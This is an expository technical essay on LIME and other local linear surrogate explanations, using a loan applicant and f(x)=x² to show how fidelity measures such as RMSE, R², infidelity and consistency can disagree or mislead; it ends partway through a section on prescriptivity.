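# Local Fidelity and the Limits of Linear Surrogate Explanations

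## How a local linear surrogate explains a prediction

A local linear surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one around a single input. Lenders, hospitals and websites rely on machine-learning models whose predictions come from hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical parameters, and reading those parameters reveals very little about why one applicant got a particular score. The surrogate method treats the complex model as a black box, f, using only its inputs and outputs. A program runs f on many variations of the input in question and fits a weighted sum of features, g, to the results. The explanation consists of the weights in g, called attributions, each of which gives the amount by which a feature raised or lowered that prediction.

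*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means the method needs no knowledge of how f works inside. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, found that 21,343 papers had cited the original paper by January 2025.

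### From one applicant to a list of weights

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will repay, and the bank lends when the estimate is at least 0.80. One applicant scores 0.71, so the bank turns her down.

LIME starts by translating the application into features that a person can read, since f may run on inputs that people can't interpret, such as strings of numbers that encode words. For a text, the readable features are indicators, one per word, set to 1 if the word is kept and 0 if it is removed. For an image, they are indicators for super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels that the program either leaves as they are or greys out. For a table, a surrogate can use the original values, so that the weight on income is the change in the surrogate's output per pound. The public Python code instead defaults to cutting every numerical feature into four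 bins at the quartiles of the training data. Each indicator is 1 when a value falls into the same bin as the applicant's, so her own row is all ones. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes this default in detail.

LIME then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input. For text, it deletes a random number of randomly chosen words, so roughly half the copies lose at least half their words. For a table, it makes 5,000 copies by default, choosing a random bin for each feature and drawing a value from inside that bin. It ignores how features go together in real applicants, so a copy may combine an age of 22 with thirty years in the same job. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's limitations, along with results that change from run to run because the copies are random.

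f then scores every copy. The cost of an explanation depends mostly on this step: Ribeiro and colleagues reported under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, here 1,000 of them) and around ten minutes for a large image network. Each copy also gets a weight that falls with its distance from the original, and the kernel width sets how quickly it falls. Finally the program selects a handful of features, fits a weighted regression on them and prints the coefficients. For the applicant the printout might read: income between £19,000 and £27,000, −0.08; two missed payments, −0.05; eight years at the same address, +0.03.

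Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the income coefficient, which is −0.08 here. When the kernel width is very large, and with enough samples, the coefficient equals the average of f over copies whose income falls in the applicant's bin, minus the average over copies whose income falls in any other bin. It therefore compares ranges of income and doesn't measure how another £500 would change her prediction within her own range.

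A very large kernel width is also closer to normal use than it sounds. In the default weighting, a copy that lands in a different bin on k features has weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width, and Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width for d features as √(0.75d). A copy in a different bin from the applicant on every feature therefore has 51% of the weight of a copy that shares all her bins. In *Understanding lime*, the guide to the R version, Pedersen and Benesty give the default as 0.75√d, which in the same formula would make that figure 41%. With ten features, only about one copy in a million shares all her bins. The neighbourhood is closer to the whole range of possible applicants, weighted somewhat towards her, than to a small region around her. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) similarly object that,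 for tables, LIME samples across the whole data distribution and relies on the weights to make the fit local.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input to explain and ξ(x) is the explanation that comes out. G is the family of candidate surrogates, in practice linear models, so that g is a constant plus one weight for each feature that is switched on. The function πₓ gives each perturbed copy its weight. L measures how badly g reproduces f on the weighted copies, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In the linear version of LIME,

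L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. For each copy, z is the version that f takes as input, and z′ is its translation into on/off indicators. D is a distance (the paper suggests cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images), and σ is the kernel width, related to Garreau and von Luxburg's ν by σ² = 2ν².

In the 2016 paper, Ω is a hard limit rather than a gradual penalty. It is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. This sparsity restriction keeps the explanation short enough to read. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares.

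Local fidelity is how closely g reproduces f on a stated neighbourhood of x. A small L indicates high fidelity only on the copies that LIME drew, with the weights it gave them. The same g can look better or worse under different sampling or a different kernel width.

In classification, f(z) is usually a probability, though the formula also allows a yes-or-no output. For the applicant, LIME fits g to her probability of 0.71 and to the probabilities of the altered copies, not to the bank's refusal. To find out whether some change would get her the loan, she would have to apply the 0.80 threshold to g's output for the changed application, and the answer is reliable only if g is still close to f there.

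### What f may contain

The applicant's case also serves to define the parts of a model's behaviour that a weighted sum can or cannot hold.

- **Main effect:** the part of f that depends on one feature alone, as when a higher income raises the predicted probability by the same amount whatever else is in the application.
- **Interaction:** the part of f that depends on several features jointly, as when an extra £5,000 of income helps an applicant with heavy debts a great deal and one without debts hardly at all.
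- **Curvature:** the change of f's slope as the input moves, as when an extra £5,000 matters much more at £20,000 than at £90,000.
- **Decision boundary:** the set of inputs at which the decision changes, here all the applications that f scores at exactly 0.80.

A linear g contains only main effects, so any interaction in f ends up in the single-feature weights or in the error. In an example from *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a neural network classed the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME assigned positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together accounted for the prediction. Someone who read each weight separately would conclude that "bad" makes a sentence more favourable.

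### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

Whether g matches f, whether f is right about the world, and whether the explanation looks sensible to a person are three separate questions. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup postings about Christianity from postings about atheism. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out postings. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This makes no sense as a way to recognise an atheist's posting, but it appears to describe the classifier correctly, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, and accuracy fell to 57.3% on a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects.

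An implausible explanation can usefully expose a flaw in the model f, but it can also come from a surrogate g that fits a sensible f badly. LIME's output looks the same in either case. In the newsgroup experiment, word counts and new web pages showed which case applied, but most LIME users have neither.

In the same paper's best-known demonstration, which has a similar structure, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that explanations change people's minds. The researchers knew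 from the classifier's behaviour on 60 further photographs that it relied on snow, but the students could not check g against f. A surrogate that highlighted snow by accident would presumably have changed their minds just as much.

The inference is riskier when the explanation is reassuring. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained why an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they wrote that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" because the mistake is reasonable. That trust is justified only if the network responded to the fretboard.

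Researchers on language models make the same distinction in different terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, since people may attach legal consequences to it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

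Faithfulness to a model's internal reasoning is a stricter requirement than local fidelity. Two models can return identical outputs near x but compute them quite differently, and a surrogate fitted only to outputs cannot distinguish them. However, anyone who can query f can measure local fidelity by comparing f's outputs with g's. Faithfulness to internal reasoning can only be tested indirectly, with results that vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls its validation an open problem.

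### The assumption of local linearity

The method assumes that a complex model is nearly linear close to any given input. Pedersen and Benesty put this most bluntly, calling it the "(big) assumption that every complex model is linear on a local scale". They say the 2016 paper does not justify it, but they consider it generally sound because one expects a model to treat two very similar cases in a predictable way.

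Calculus partly justifies using a linear surrogate near x. If f is smooth, a small step δ away from x changes f by the slope times δ, plus a remainder of at most ½M|δ|², where M is a bound on the curvature nearby. Halving the radius cuts the worst-case error to a quarter. A linear g can therefore approximate any smooth f as accurately as one likes within a small enough neighbourhood. However, the theorem doesn't give the size of that neighbourhood, and LIME doesn't estimate it by default.

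Not every f is smooth. A random forest is piecewise constant, so close enough to almost any x its slope is zero and the best linear fit is a constant. On/off features raise a different difficulty because they can't be changed by small amounts. For example, the smallest possible removal from a four-word sentence is one word, a quarter of the sentence. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) examined the belief that a black box is simpler within a smaller neighborhood. They found a case where LIME with a very small kernel width returned a coefficient of zero for every feature. Nearly all the sample weight had fallen on the original input, so the other samples had almost no influence on the fit.

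Ribeiro and colleagues held that an explanation must be at least locally faithful to be meaningful, but they claimed only that approximating a model locally is much more feasible than doing so globally. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* says that approximation near an individual instance "may be feasible". The main paper also gives two ways local approximation can fail. First, the interpretable features may be too weak to express what f responds to. For example, the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Second, if f is "highly non-linear even in the locality of the prediction", there may be no faithful linear explanation.

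As a remedy, they proposed estimating the fit on the perturbed copies and showing the estimate to the user. A poor estimate could also prompt a switch to another family of surrogates, but they left this to future work, saying that linear explanations had worked quite well in their experiments. One of those experiments tested whether LIME recovers the features that a simple model is known to use.

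By November, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had become less comfortable with linear explanations. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they proposed if-then rules instead, arguing in part that users given a locally faithful linear explanation cannot easily tell where the local region ends, or where within it the approximation is better or worse. Measuring low fidelity also doesn't identify its cause. Knab and colleagues point out that the perturbed copies may miss the relevant region, or the surrogate may be too simple for what f does there. Better sampling would help only with the first problem.

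## Measuring the match between surrogate and model

Different scores for comparing f's outputs with g's can give very different results for the same surrogate. Some measure how far apart the outputs are, some measure how much of f's variation g reproduces, and some check only whether f and g produce the same decision. The result also depends on which inputs the tester compares, and this choice can matter as much as the formula.

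### Scores for numerical outputs

One possible measure of the match is L, the weighted sum of squared gaps that LIME minimises, where zero is a perfect match. Doubling the number of copies roughly doubles L, and narrowing the kernel lowers it because every altered copy then has a smaller weight. Choosing the kernel width by minimising L on a fixed set of copies would therefore select the narrowest width available. Dividing L by the sum of the weights gives an average squared gap and removes this arithmetic effect.

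The square root of the average squared gap is the RMSE. Over m equally weighted inputs near x,

RMSE = √[ (1/m) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ]

RMSE is in f's own units, so it is easy to compare with a difference that matters to the user. The loan applicant scored 0.71 and needed 0.80, which leaves her 0.09 short. An RMSE of 0.02 is small next to that gap, but an RMSE of 0.10 would make the surrogate nearly useless for working out how to get the loan. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses RMSE this way, comparing predicted probabilities on 50,000 synthetic samples within a stated radius of the input.

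R² compares the squared gaps with the variation in f itself:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of f over the same inputs, and in a weighted version each term is multiplied by its weight. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the constant f̄. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that negative values mean the explanation does worse than a constant. A least-squares surrogate with a constant term can't score below 0 on the copies used to fit it, so its score can be negative only on other inputs.

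R² is also the score LIME users are most likely to see. According to the documentation of the Python package lime, its fitting function returns the explanation's R² and g's output at the original input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, treats an R² close to 0 as a sign that the explanation misses the model's local behaviour and is therefore unreliable.

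Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as an expectation over a distribution Nₓ of inputs around x:

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E over x′ ∼ Nₓ of [ (g(x′) − f(x′))² ]

This is the square of the RMSE, so a lower value means a closer match, despite the name. If Nₓ puts all its probability on x, the formula reduces to (g(x) − f(x))², which they call point fidelity.

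Point fidelity alone is a poor test. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) point out in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* that an explanation with a weight of zero on every feature and a constant equal to f(x) has perfect point fidelity. For the applicant, this explanation would be the constant 0.71 and a list of zeros. It would predict her score exactly but could be arbitrarily wrong about anyone else's.

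In practice the two scores can still be very close. The 2019 paper reports both for LIME on seven regression datasets, using a normal distribution around each test input with a spread of 0.1 standard deviations per feature. On house prices both were 0.14, and on a dataset about communities they were 0.100 and 0.110. LIME fits its surrogate over a much wider region, so most of its error is probably an offset already present at x. For MAPLE, a method by Plumb and colleagues that fits each local line to training points that a random forest groups with x, the error on the communities data almost doubled, from 0.16 at x to 0.31 in the region around it.

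There is some evidence that neighbourhood fidelity is related to how useful an explanation is to people. Plumb and colleagues asked 60 people to bring a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, with a local explanation to guide them. After exclusions, 54 people took an average of 11.45 steps with an ordinary neural network and 8.00 with a network trained to have more faithful local explanations. The study compared two models rather than two explanations of one model, so part of the gain may come from the second network's predictions being easier to move into the target range.

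### A worked example: f(x) = x²

The function f(x) = x² has constant curvature, and it is simple enough to work out every score by hand. Suppose that the samples come from a normal distribution with mean x₀ and standard deviation s. Each sample is then x′ = x₀ + s·z, where z is a standard normal variable, and

f(x′) = x₀² + 2x₀s·z + s²z²

A line can reproduce the middle term exactly. The last term has an average of s² and no correlation with z, so the best a line can do is add s² to its constant. The least-squares line is therefore

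g(x′) = x₀² + s² + 2x₀ · (x′ − x₀)

Its slope is 2x₀, the true slope of f at x₀, whatever the value of s. The error that remains is s²(z² − 1). Since z² has a variance of 2, the mean squared error is 2s⁴, which gives

RMSE = √2 · s²

R² = 4x₀²s² / (4x₀²s² + 2s⁴) = 2x₀² / (2x₀² + s²)

A workshop version of the 2019 paper (Plumb, Al-Shedivat et al., 2019) gives a general formula for the expected squared residual of the best local line, and this formula leads to the same 2s⁴.

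At x₀ = 1 and s = 0.5, the line is 2x′ − 0.75. The table compares it with the tangent to the curve and with the constant explanation described above.

| Surrogate at x₀ = 1, s = 0.5 | Point fidelity (lower is better) | Neighbourhood fidelity (lower is better) | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line, 2x′ − 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Tangent, 2x′ − 1 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
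| Constant, 1 | 0 | 1.1875 | 1.09 | −0.06 |

Point fidelity ranks the best line last, because that line is the only one of these surrogates whose output differs from the model's at x₀. The other scores rank it first.

At x₀ = 0, the best line is flat, which is the correct slope at that point, and the RMSE tends to zero as s shrinks, falling from 0.014 at s = 0.1 to 0.00014 at s = 0.01. Yet R² is 0 for every s, so this explanation would be unreliable by the interpretation in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. R² stays at 0 because f hardly varies near x₀, and all of that variation is curvature. R² could also be low for an applicant with a very safe score. If f returns between 0.97 and 0.98 for every application near hers, a low R² has no bearing on whether she gets the loan.

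RMSE can mislead in the opposite direction. When x₀ = 0.01 and s = 0.01, the correct slope is 0.02, but a faulty explainer might return a line with the right average height and a slope of −0.02. The RMSE is only 0.0004 because the line and the function are both nearly flat, whereas the R² is −2. Someone who looked only at the RMSE would accept an explanation whose single weight has the wrong sign.

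A tester needs RMSE to judge whether the gap between surrogate and model is large enough to matter, and R² to judge whether the surrogate's weights account for the changes in f. The two are related by R² = 1 − RMSE² / Var(f), where Var(f) is the variance of f over the neighbourhood. A reader can therefore calculate R² from the RMSE and the standard deviation of f.

### Scores for decisions

The applicant may care less about her exact probability than about whether the bank lends. Laugel and colleagues score a surrogate on decisions of this kind:

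LocalFid(x, g) = Acc over xᵢ in Vₓ of ( f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ) )

Vₓ is a ball centred on x, from which the tester draws inputs uniformly, and Acc is a measure of agreement such as accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which f and g make the same decision. With f's decisions as the correct labels, AUC is the probability that g gives a higher output to a randomly chosen input that f accepts than to a randomly chosen input that f rejects, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Laugel and colleagues express the ball's radius as a percentage of the distance from x to the furthest point in the dataset. They set the radius after fitting g and use it only to evaluate g.

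Decision scores ignore some large gaps between f and g and penalise some tiny ones. If f returns 0.81 and g returns 0.99, both outputs lead to a loan, so the gap of 0.18 does not affect the score. If f returns 0.79 and g returns 0.81, only g's output leads to a loan, so the gap of 0.02 counts as a disagreement.

Accuracy is also easy to inflate. When f refuses 95% of the applications in the ball, a surrogate that gives every application the same low score has an accuracy of 0.95 but an AUC of 0.5. If the ball lies entirely on the refusal side of the decision boundary, that surrogate has perfect accuracy, and AUC is undefined because f accepts no applications there. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small to reach the boundary and leave this problem to later work.

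Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, start from a slightly different object. For them, a local explanation is a region Rₓ around x together with a simple classifier gₓ that approximates f inside it. The local loss is the probability that the two disagree:

L(E, f, x) = Pr over x′ ∼ μ of [ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given x′ ∈ Rₓ ]

E is the method that produces the explanations, and μ is the distribution of real data. A local loss of 0.08 means gₓ gives a different decision from the model for 8% of the real applicants in the region. This can differ a good deal from a score on points spread uniformly through a ball, because many of those points may be applications nobody would ever submit. For models that output numbers, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest the mean squared difference instead.

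### Perfect fidelity with no information

An explainer can reduce the local loss to zero by shrinking the region to the single point x and using a classifier that always outputs f(x). The applicant then learns only that the bank refused her, which she already knew. If the region instead covers every possible input and the loss is still low, the bank could use g instead of f.

The same thing happens to the numerical scores. In the x² example at x₀ = 1, R² rises towards 1 and the RMSE falls towards 0 as s shrinks. At s = 0 the only sample is the point itself, so every line through it fits perfectly and the weight could be any number. The documentation of eli5, another Python library that implements LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that the generated data are too easy and uniform, or that the weights have made the area around the example "too small to be interesting".

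To keep track of this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the local mass as the share of real data that falls inside the region:

Λ(E, f, x) = Pr over x′ ∼ μ of [ x′ ∈ Rₓ ]

They treat coverage as a property of an explanation, not as a grade, because it is unclear what the ideal value would be. Readers still need to know the coverage to interpret the loss. A 2% error rate is substantial information about the model if the explanation covers a tenth of all applicants, but hardly any if it covers one in a million.

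The local mass can easily be very small. Suppose an explanation covers only people who share the applicant's quartile bin on all ten features. If the features were independent, the local mass would be about one in a million, and a bank with 200,000 applications on file would probably have no one else to test the explanation on. Correlations between features would raise this mass, perhaps by a lot. A small mass also makes explanations hard for an outsider to audit.

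LIME's weighting has no sharp edge, so anyone who wants the local mass of a LIME explanation must first choose a cut-off.

### Fitting copies and fresh copies

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating how well g fits from the same perturbed copies used to fit it. The lime package does the same, with a fitting function that takes one set of copies and returns both the weights and their R².

This inflates the score by an amount that depends on the number of weights and copies. If f's outputs were pure noise, a least-squares surrogate with p weights and n equally weighted copies would still have an R² of about p/(n − 1) on those copies. For a table with ten features and the default 5,000 copies, that is 0.002, which is negligible. For images, the package defaults to 1,000 copies and a limit of 100,000 features, so in practice it keeps every super-pixel. With 200 super-pixels, the R² on pure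 noise could be around 0.2, or somewhat less with the package's default ridge regression, which shrinks the weights. When the copies are random, the part of a real f that a linear surrogate cannot reproduce has much the same effect as noise.

Plumb and colleagues note that a local linear fit has zero error when there are fewer samples than features.

A narrow kernel makes the problem worse because it gives most copies almost no weight. If 20 of the 5,000 copies carry nearly all the weight, a surrogate with ten features is in effect fitting 20 points, and noise alone would produce an R² above 0.5.

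Evaluating g on fresh copies avoids this problem but requires more queries to f. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another kind of local surrogate, creates neighbours by adding bounded random noise to the input and splits them into two sets. It builds the surrogate from one set and calculates R² on the other. Testing on fresh copies from the same distribution guards against a fit that is good only by chance, but it can't show that the distribution was a bad choice.

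### Where the tester looks

In the x² example at x₀ = 1, R² is 0.995 for a sampling spread of s = 0.1, 0.89 for s = 0.5, 0.67 for s = 1 and 0.33 for s = 2. The slope is 2 in all four cases, so explainers that differed only in s would give the same weight with scores ranging from nearly perfect to poor.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports a similar pattern on classifiers. For each radius, it fits 500 surrogates to different random draws from a ball around the input. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell and the coefficients changed.

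Fidelity does not always fall with distance, though. That experiment refits the surrogate at every radius, but when Laugel and colleagues held a LIME surrogate fixed and varied only the ball used to judge it, fidelity was worse in small balls than in large ones, because LIME had fitted the broad shape of the model and missed its local detail.

The choice of spread can reverse a comparison between methods. In the 2018 paper, Plumb and colleagues used MAPLE and LIME to explain a support vector regression on eight datasets, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At a judging spread of 0.1, MAPLE had the lower RMSE on seven datasets, and LIME's lead on the eighth was not statistically significant. At a spread of 0.25, MAPLE was still significantly better on four datasets, but LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features (70 to 103).

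Plumb and colleagues argue that a spread of 0.25 is unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. This is reasonable, since with 103 features a typical sample at that spread lies about 2.5 standard deviations from x, compared with 0.7 for eight features. But the metric provides no basis for choosing 0.1 either, and the ranking depends on which of the two values is used.

Some datasets are less sensitive. In the 2019 paper, Plumb and colleagues varied the spread on the house-price data and found that LIME's neighbourhood fidelity worsened only slightly as the spread grew.

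Methods are harder to compare when each has its own neighbourhood. *ABLE* tests each of its competitors on samples from the neighbourhood that method prescribes. This is fair in that each surrogate is tested on the inputs it was designed for, but a method with a smaller or smoother region can score higher without approximating f any better. A common set of test inputs would separate the two effects, though someone would still have to choose it.

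R² also depends on where the sampling distribution is centred. With binning switched off and the sample_around_instance option left at its default, the lime package draws numerical features from a normal distribution centred on the training-data averages. Many of the copies used to compute R² may then resemble the average applicant more than the one who asked for an explanation, although the kernel gives them less weight.

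*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) defines its neighbourhood precisely enough to reproduce. Each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 that probability is one half, and the samples are uniform over all possible inputs. At σ = 2 it is 0.88, so with ten features about 28% of samples are identical to x. A larger σ therefore means a smaller neighbourhood here but a wider one in LIME's kernel, so reporting "σ = 2" without saying how σ is defined would be of little use to a reader.

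### Averages over many inputs

Researchers who compare explainers usually want one figure for a whole dataset, and averaging is the easiest way to get it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, measures LIME's fidelity as the mean R² across all test cases. Laugel and colleagues also average, but they report the standard deviation too. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, LIME had a mean AUC of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21. One standard deviation below the mean is 0.46, so a fair number of individual explanations were probably no better than chance.

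Individual cases can be much worse than the average. For the ordinary neural network on house prices, Plumb and colleagues report an average neighbourhood fidelity of 0.14, but the figure for LIME's explanation of one randomly chosen house was 1.15. Because they had scaled prices to a variance of 1, the surrogate's squared error around that house was larger than the variance of prices in the entire dataset. On red wines the average was 0.033, and the five examples they print range from 0.021 to 0.61.

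Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg avoid the average for this reason. They let the user set an error threshold γ and then count the inputs whose local loss reaches it:

L_γ(E, f) = Pr over x ∼ μ of [ L(E, f, x) ≥ γ ]

Suppose one explainer has a local loss of 0.05 for every applicant, and another has a loss of 0 for 90% of applicants and 0.5 for the remaining 10%. Both have an average loss of 0.05. With γ = 0.1, the first explainer's share of bad explanations is 0 and the second's is 10%. For that 10% of applicants, gₓ matches f's decisions no more often than a coin toss would, and these applicants could easily share a trait, such as a short credit history.

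The choice of threshold matters, since at γ = 0.6 both explainers would look flawless. Reporting the share at several thresholds avoids this problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that even a very low share doesn't make an explainer trustworthy, because a provider could give explanations that match f closely and still mislead people in some other way.

### What a fidelity report should state

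For a single explanation, a reader needs to know:

- which output of f the tester compared with g, whether a probability or a decision at a stated threshold
- the distribution or region of test inputs, including its centre, its spread or radius, the units and any weights
- the number of test inputs, and whether they are fresh or the ones used to fit g
- the RMSE and R² together, and the gap between g(x) and f(x)
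- the local mass, with the cut-off used if the method has no sharp region.

For a set of explanations, the report should add the share that fail a stated threshold and describe who or what the failures are.

For the loan applicant, such a report might state that the tester drew 2,000 fresh applications uniformly from a ball around hers, and that the ball contained 0.3% of last year's applicants. The bank's probability had a standard deviation of 0.05 over the 2,000 applications, and the surrogate had an RMSE of 0.02 and an R² of 0.84. At her application, g gave 0.72 and f gave 0.71. The tester ran the same test for 1,000 other applicants, and R² was below 0.5 for 12% of them, most of whom were self-employed.

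## Scores for feature weights and how those scores are checked

The loan applicant would read the weights in g and probably never look at its outputs. RMSE and R² test the outputs, but different weights can produce equally good outputs. If rent rises in step with income in every test application, a surrogate that puts all the weight on income can reproduce f just as well as one that splits it between income and rent. Researchers have therefore designed scores for the attributions themselves. Most of these scores are computed by altering some features and comparing the change in f with the change that the attributions imply.

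### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of a list of attributions φ as

INFD(φ, f, x) = E over I of [ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I is a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from x, φ·I is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the inner bracket is the actual change in f's output. A perfect score is zero. Infidelity equals the neighbourhood fidelity of a line forced to pass through f(x). For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1 with a spread of 0.5, the weight 2 has an infidelity of 0.1875, which is also the tangent's neighbourhood fidelity.

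The tester must choose the distribution of I, and this choice determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attributions are the slopes of f at x. If the tester instead sets one feature at a time to zero, the best method is occlusion, which scores a feature by how far f falls without it. If the tester sets random groups of features to zero, with particular probabilities, Shapley values are best. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on f over all the orders in which one could add the features to a blank input, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known method based on it.

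Even for a very simple model, infidelity can depend heavily on which words the tester removes. Take a classifier that gives a film review a score of 0.50, plus 0.35 if it contains "excellent" or "superb" or both, plus 0.05 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.90. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight versions of the review, equally weighted, gives 0.175 to "excellent", 0.175 to "superb" and 0.05 to "funny". If the tester removes one word at a time, these weights have an infidelity of 0.020. Weights of 0, 0 and 0.05 have an infidelity of zero, because removing either word of praise doesn't change the score while the other is present. If the tester removes all three words together, the surrogate's weights have an infidelity of zero and the other set has an infidelity of 0.12.

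### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test uses the attributions only to rank the features. The tester removes features from most to least important and records f's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) describes several variants for images. Bach and colleagues alter single pixels, while Samek and colleagues alter regions and average the fall in output, a score called Region Perturbation.

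Researchers working on text often use a single step of each test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in f after removing the top-ranked words, where a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall in f after removing all the other words, where a small fall is good. In the film review, "excellent" alone has a sufficiency of 0.05 and "funny" alone has 0.35, so sufficiency favors "excellent". But removing "excellent" leaves f unchanged, while removing "funny" lowers it by 0.05, so comprehensiveness favors "funny". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

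Two related scores use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the drop in f with the sum of the removed features' attributions. Faithfulness estimate is similar but removes one feature or region at a time. Halving every weight leaves both scores unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

All these tests need a rule for what "removed" means, because most models can't run with a feature missing. The tester might paint a region black, delete a word or substitute the average income. The altered input may be unlike anything in f's training data, and f's output may then change because of the black patch rather than the loss of what it covered. A replacement can also remove too little. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels may be nearly meaningless because the surrounding pixels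 still carry the information, so they delete square patches instead.

An explainer also has an advantage if it removes features the same way the test does. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) computes its scores with the removal rule that its explainers use. Methods with similar rankings also get similar scores, which suggests that the arithmetic is right but doesn't show whether the removal rule was sensible.

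### Consistency and sufficiency across inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered inputs altogether. They ask whether real inputs with the same explanation also get the same decision. With e(x) as the explanation of x and μ as the distribution of real data, they define

consistency(x) = Pr over x′ ∼ μ of [ f(x′) = f(x), given e(x′) = e(x) ]

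sufficiency(x) = Pr over x′ ∼ μ of [ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ]

If the bank explains a refusal by "two missed payments and income below £20,000", this kind of sufficiency is the share of all applicants fitting that description whom the bank refuses. It doesn't involve deleting words. A list of LIME weights doesn't define which other applicants it covers, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only the consistency of such methods.

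LIME is not perfectly consistent. Two applicants who share every bin have the same readable features and therefore the same surrogate, but f might score one at 0.79 and the other at 0.81. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions always add up to f(x) minus a fixed baseline, so identical attributions imply identical outputs. This guarantee is weak, because a method that always assigned the entire difference to the applicant's postcode would also be perfectly consistent.

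Consistency is also hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is distinct, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5. Real-valued weights are nearly always distinct. On Adult, an income dataset, the true consistency of unrounded SHAP is 1, but their estimate was 0.02. The estimate was 0.11 when they rounded the values to two digits and 0.95 when they rounded to one.

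Which method is most consistent can also depend on the population. When the Adult dataset was split into two groups with different shares of high earners, a rule-based method called Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP had the highest in the other.

### Prescriptivity

The applicant may want to use the weights as advice. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, present LEAF, a Python framework that includes a score for this purpose. LEAF finds x′, the closest point to x at which g reaches the decision threshold y′, and then checks f there:

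x′ = x + (y′ − g(x)) · w / |w|²

prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C), with C = max(y′, 1 − y′)

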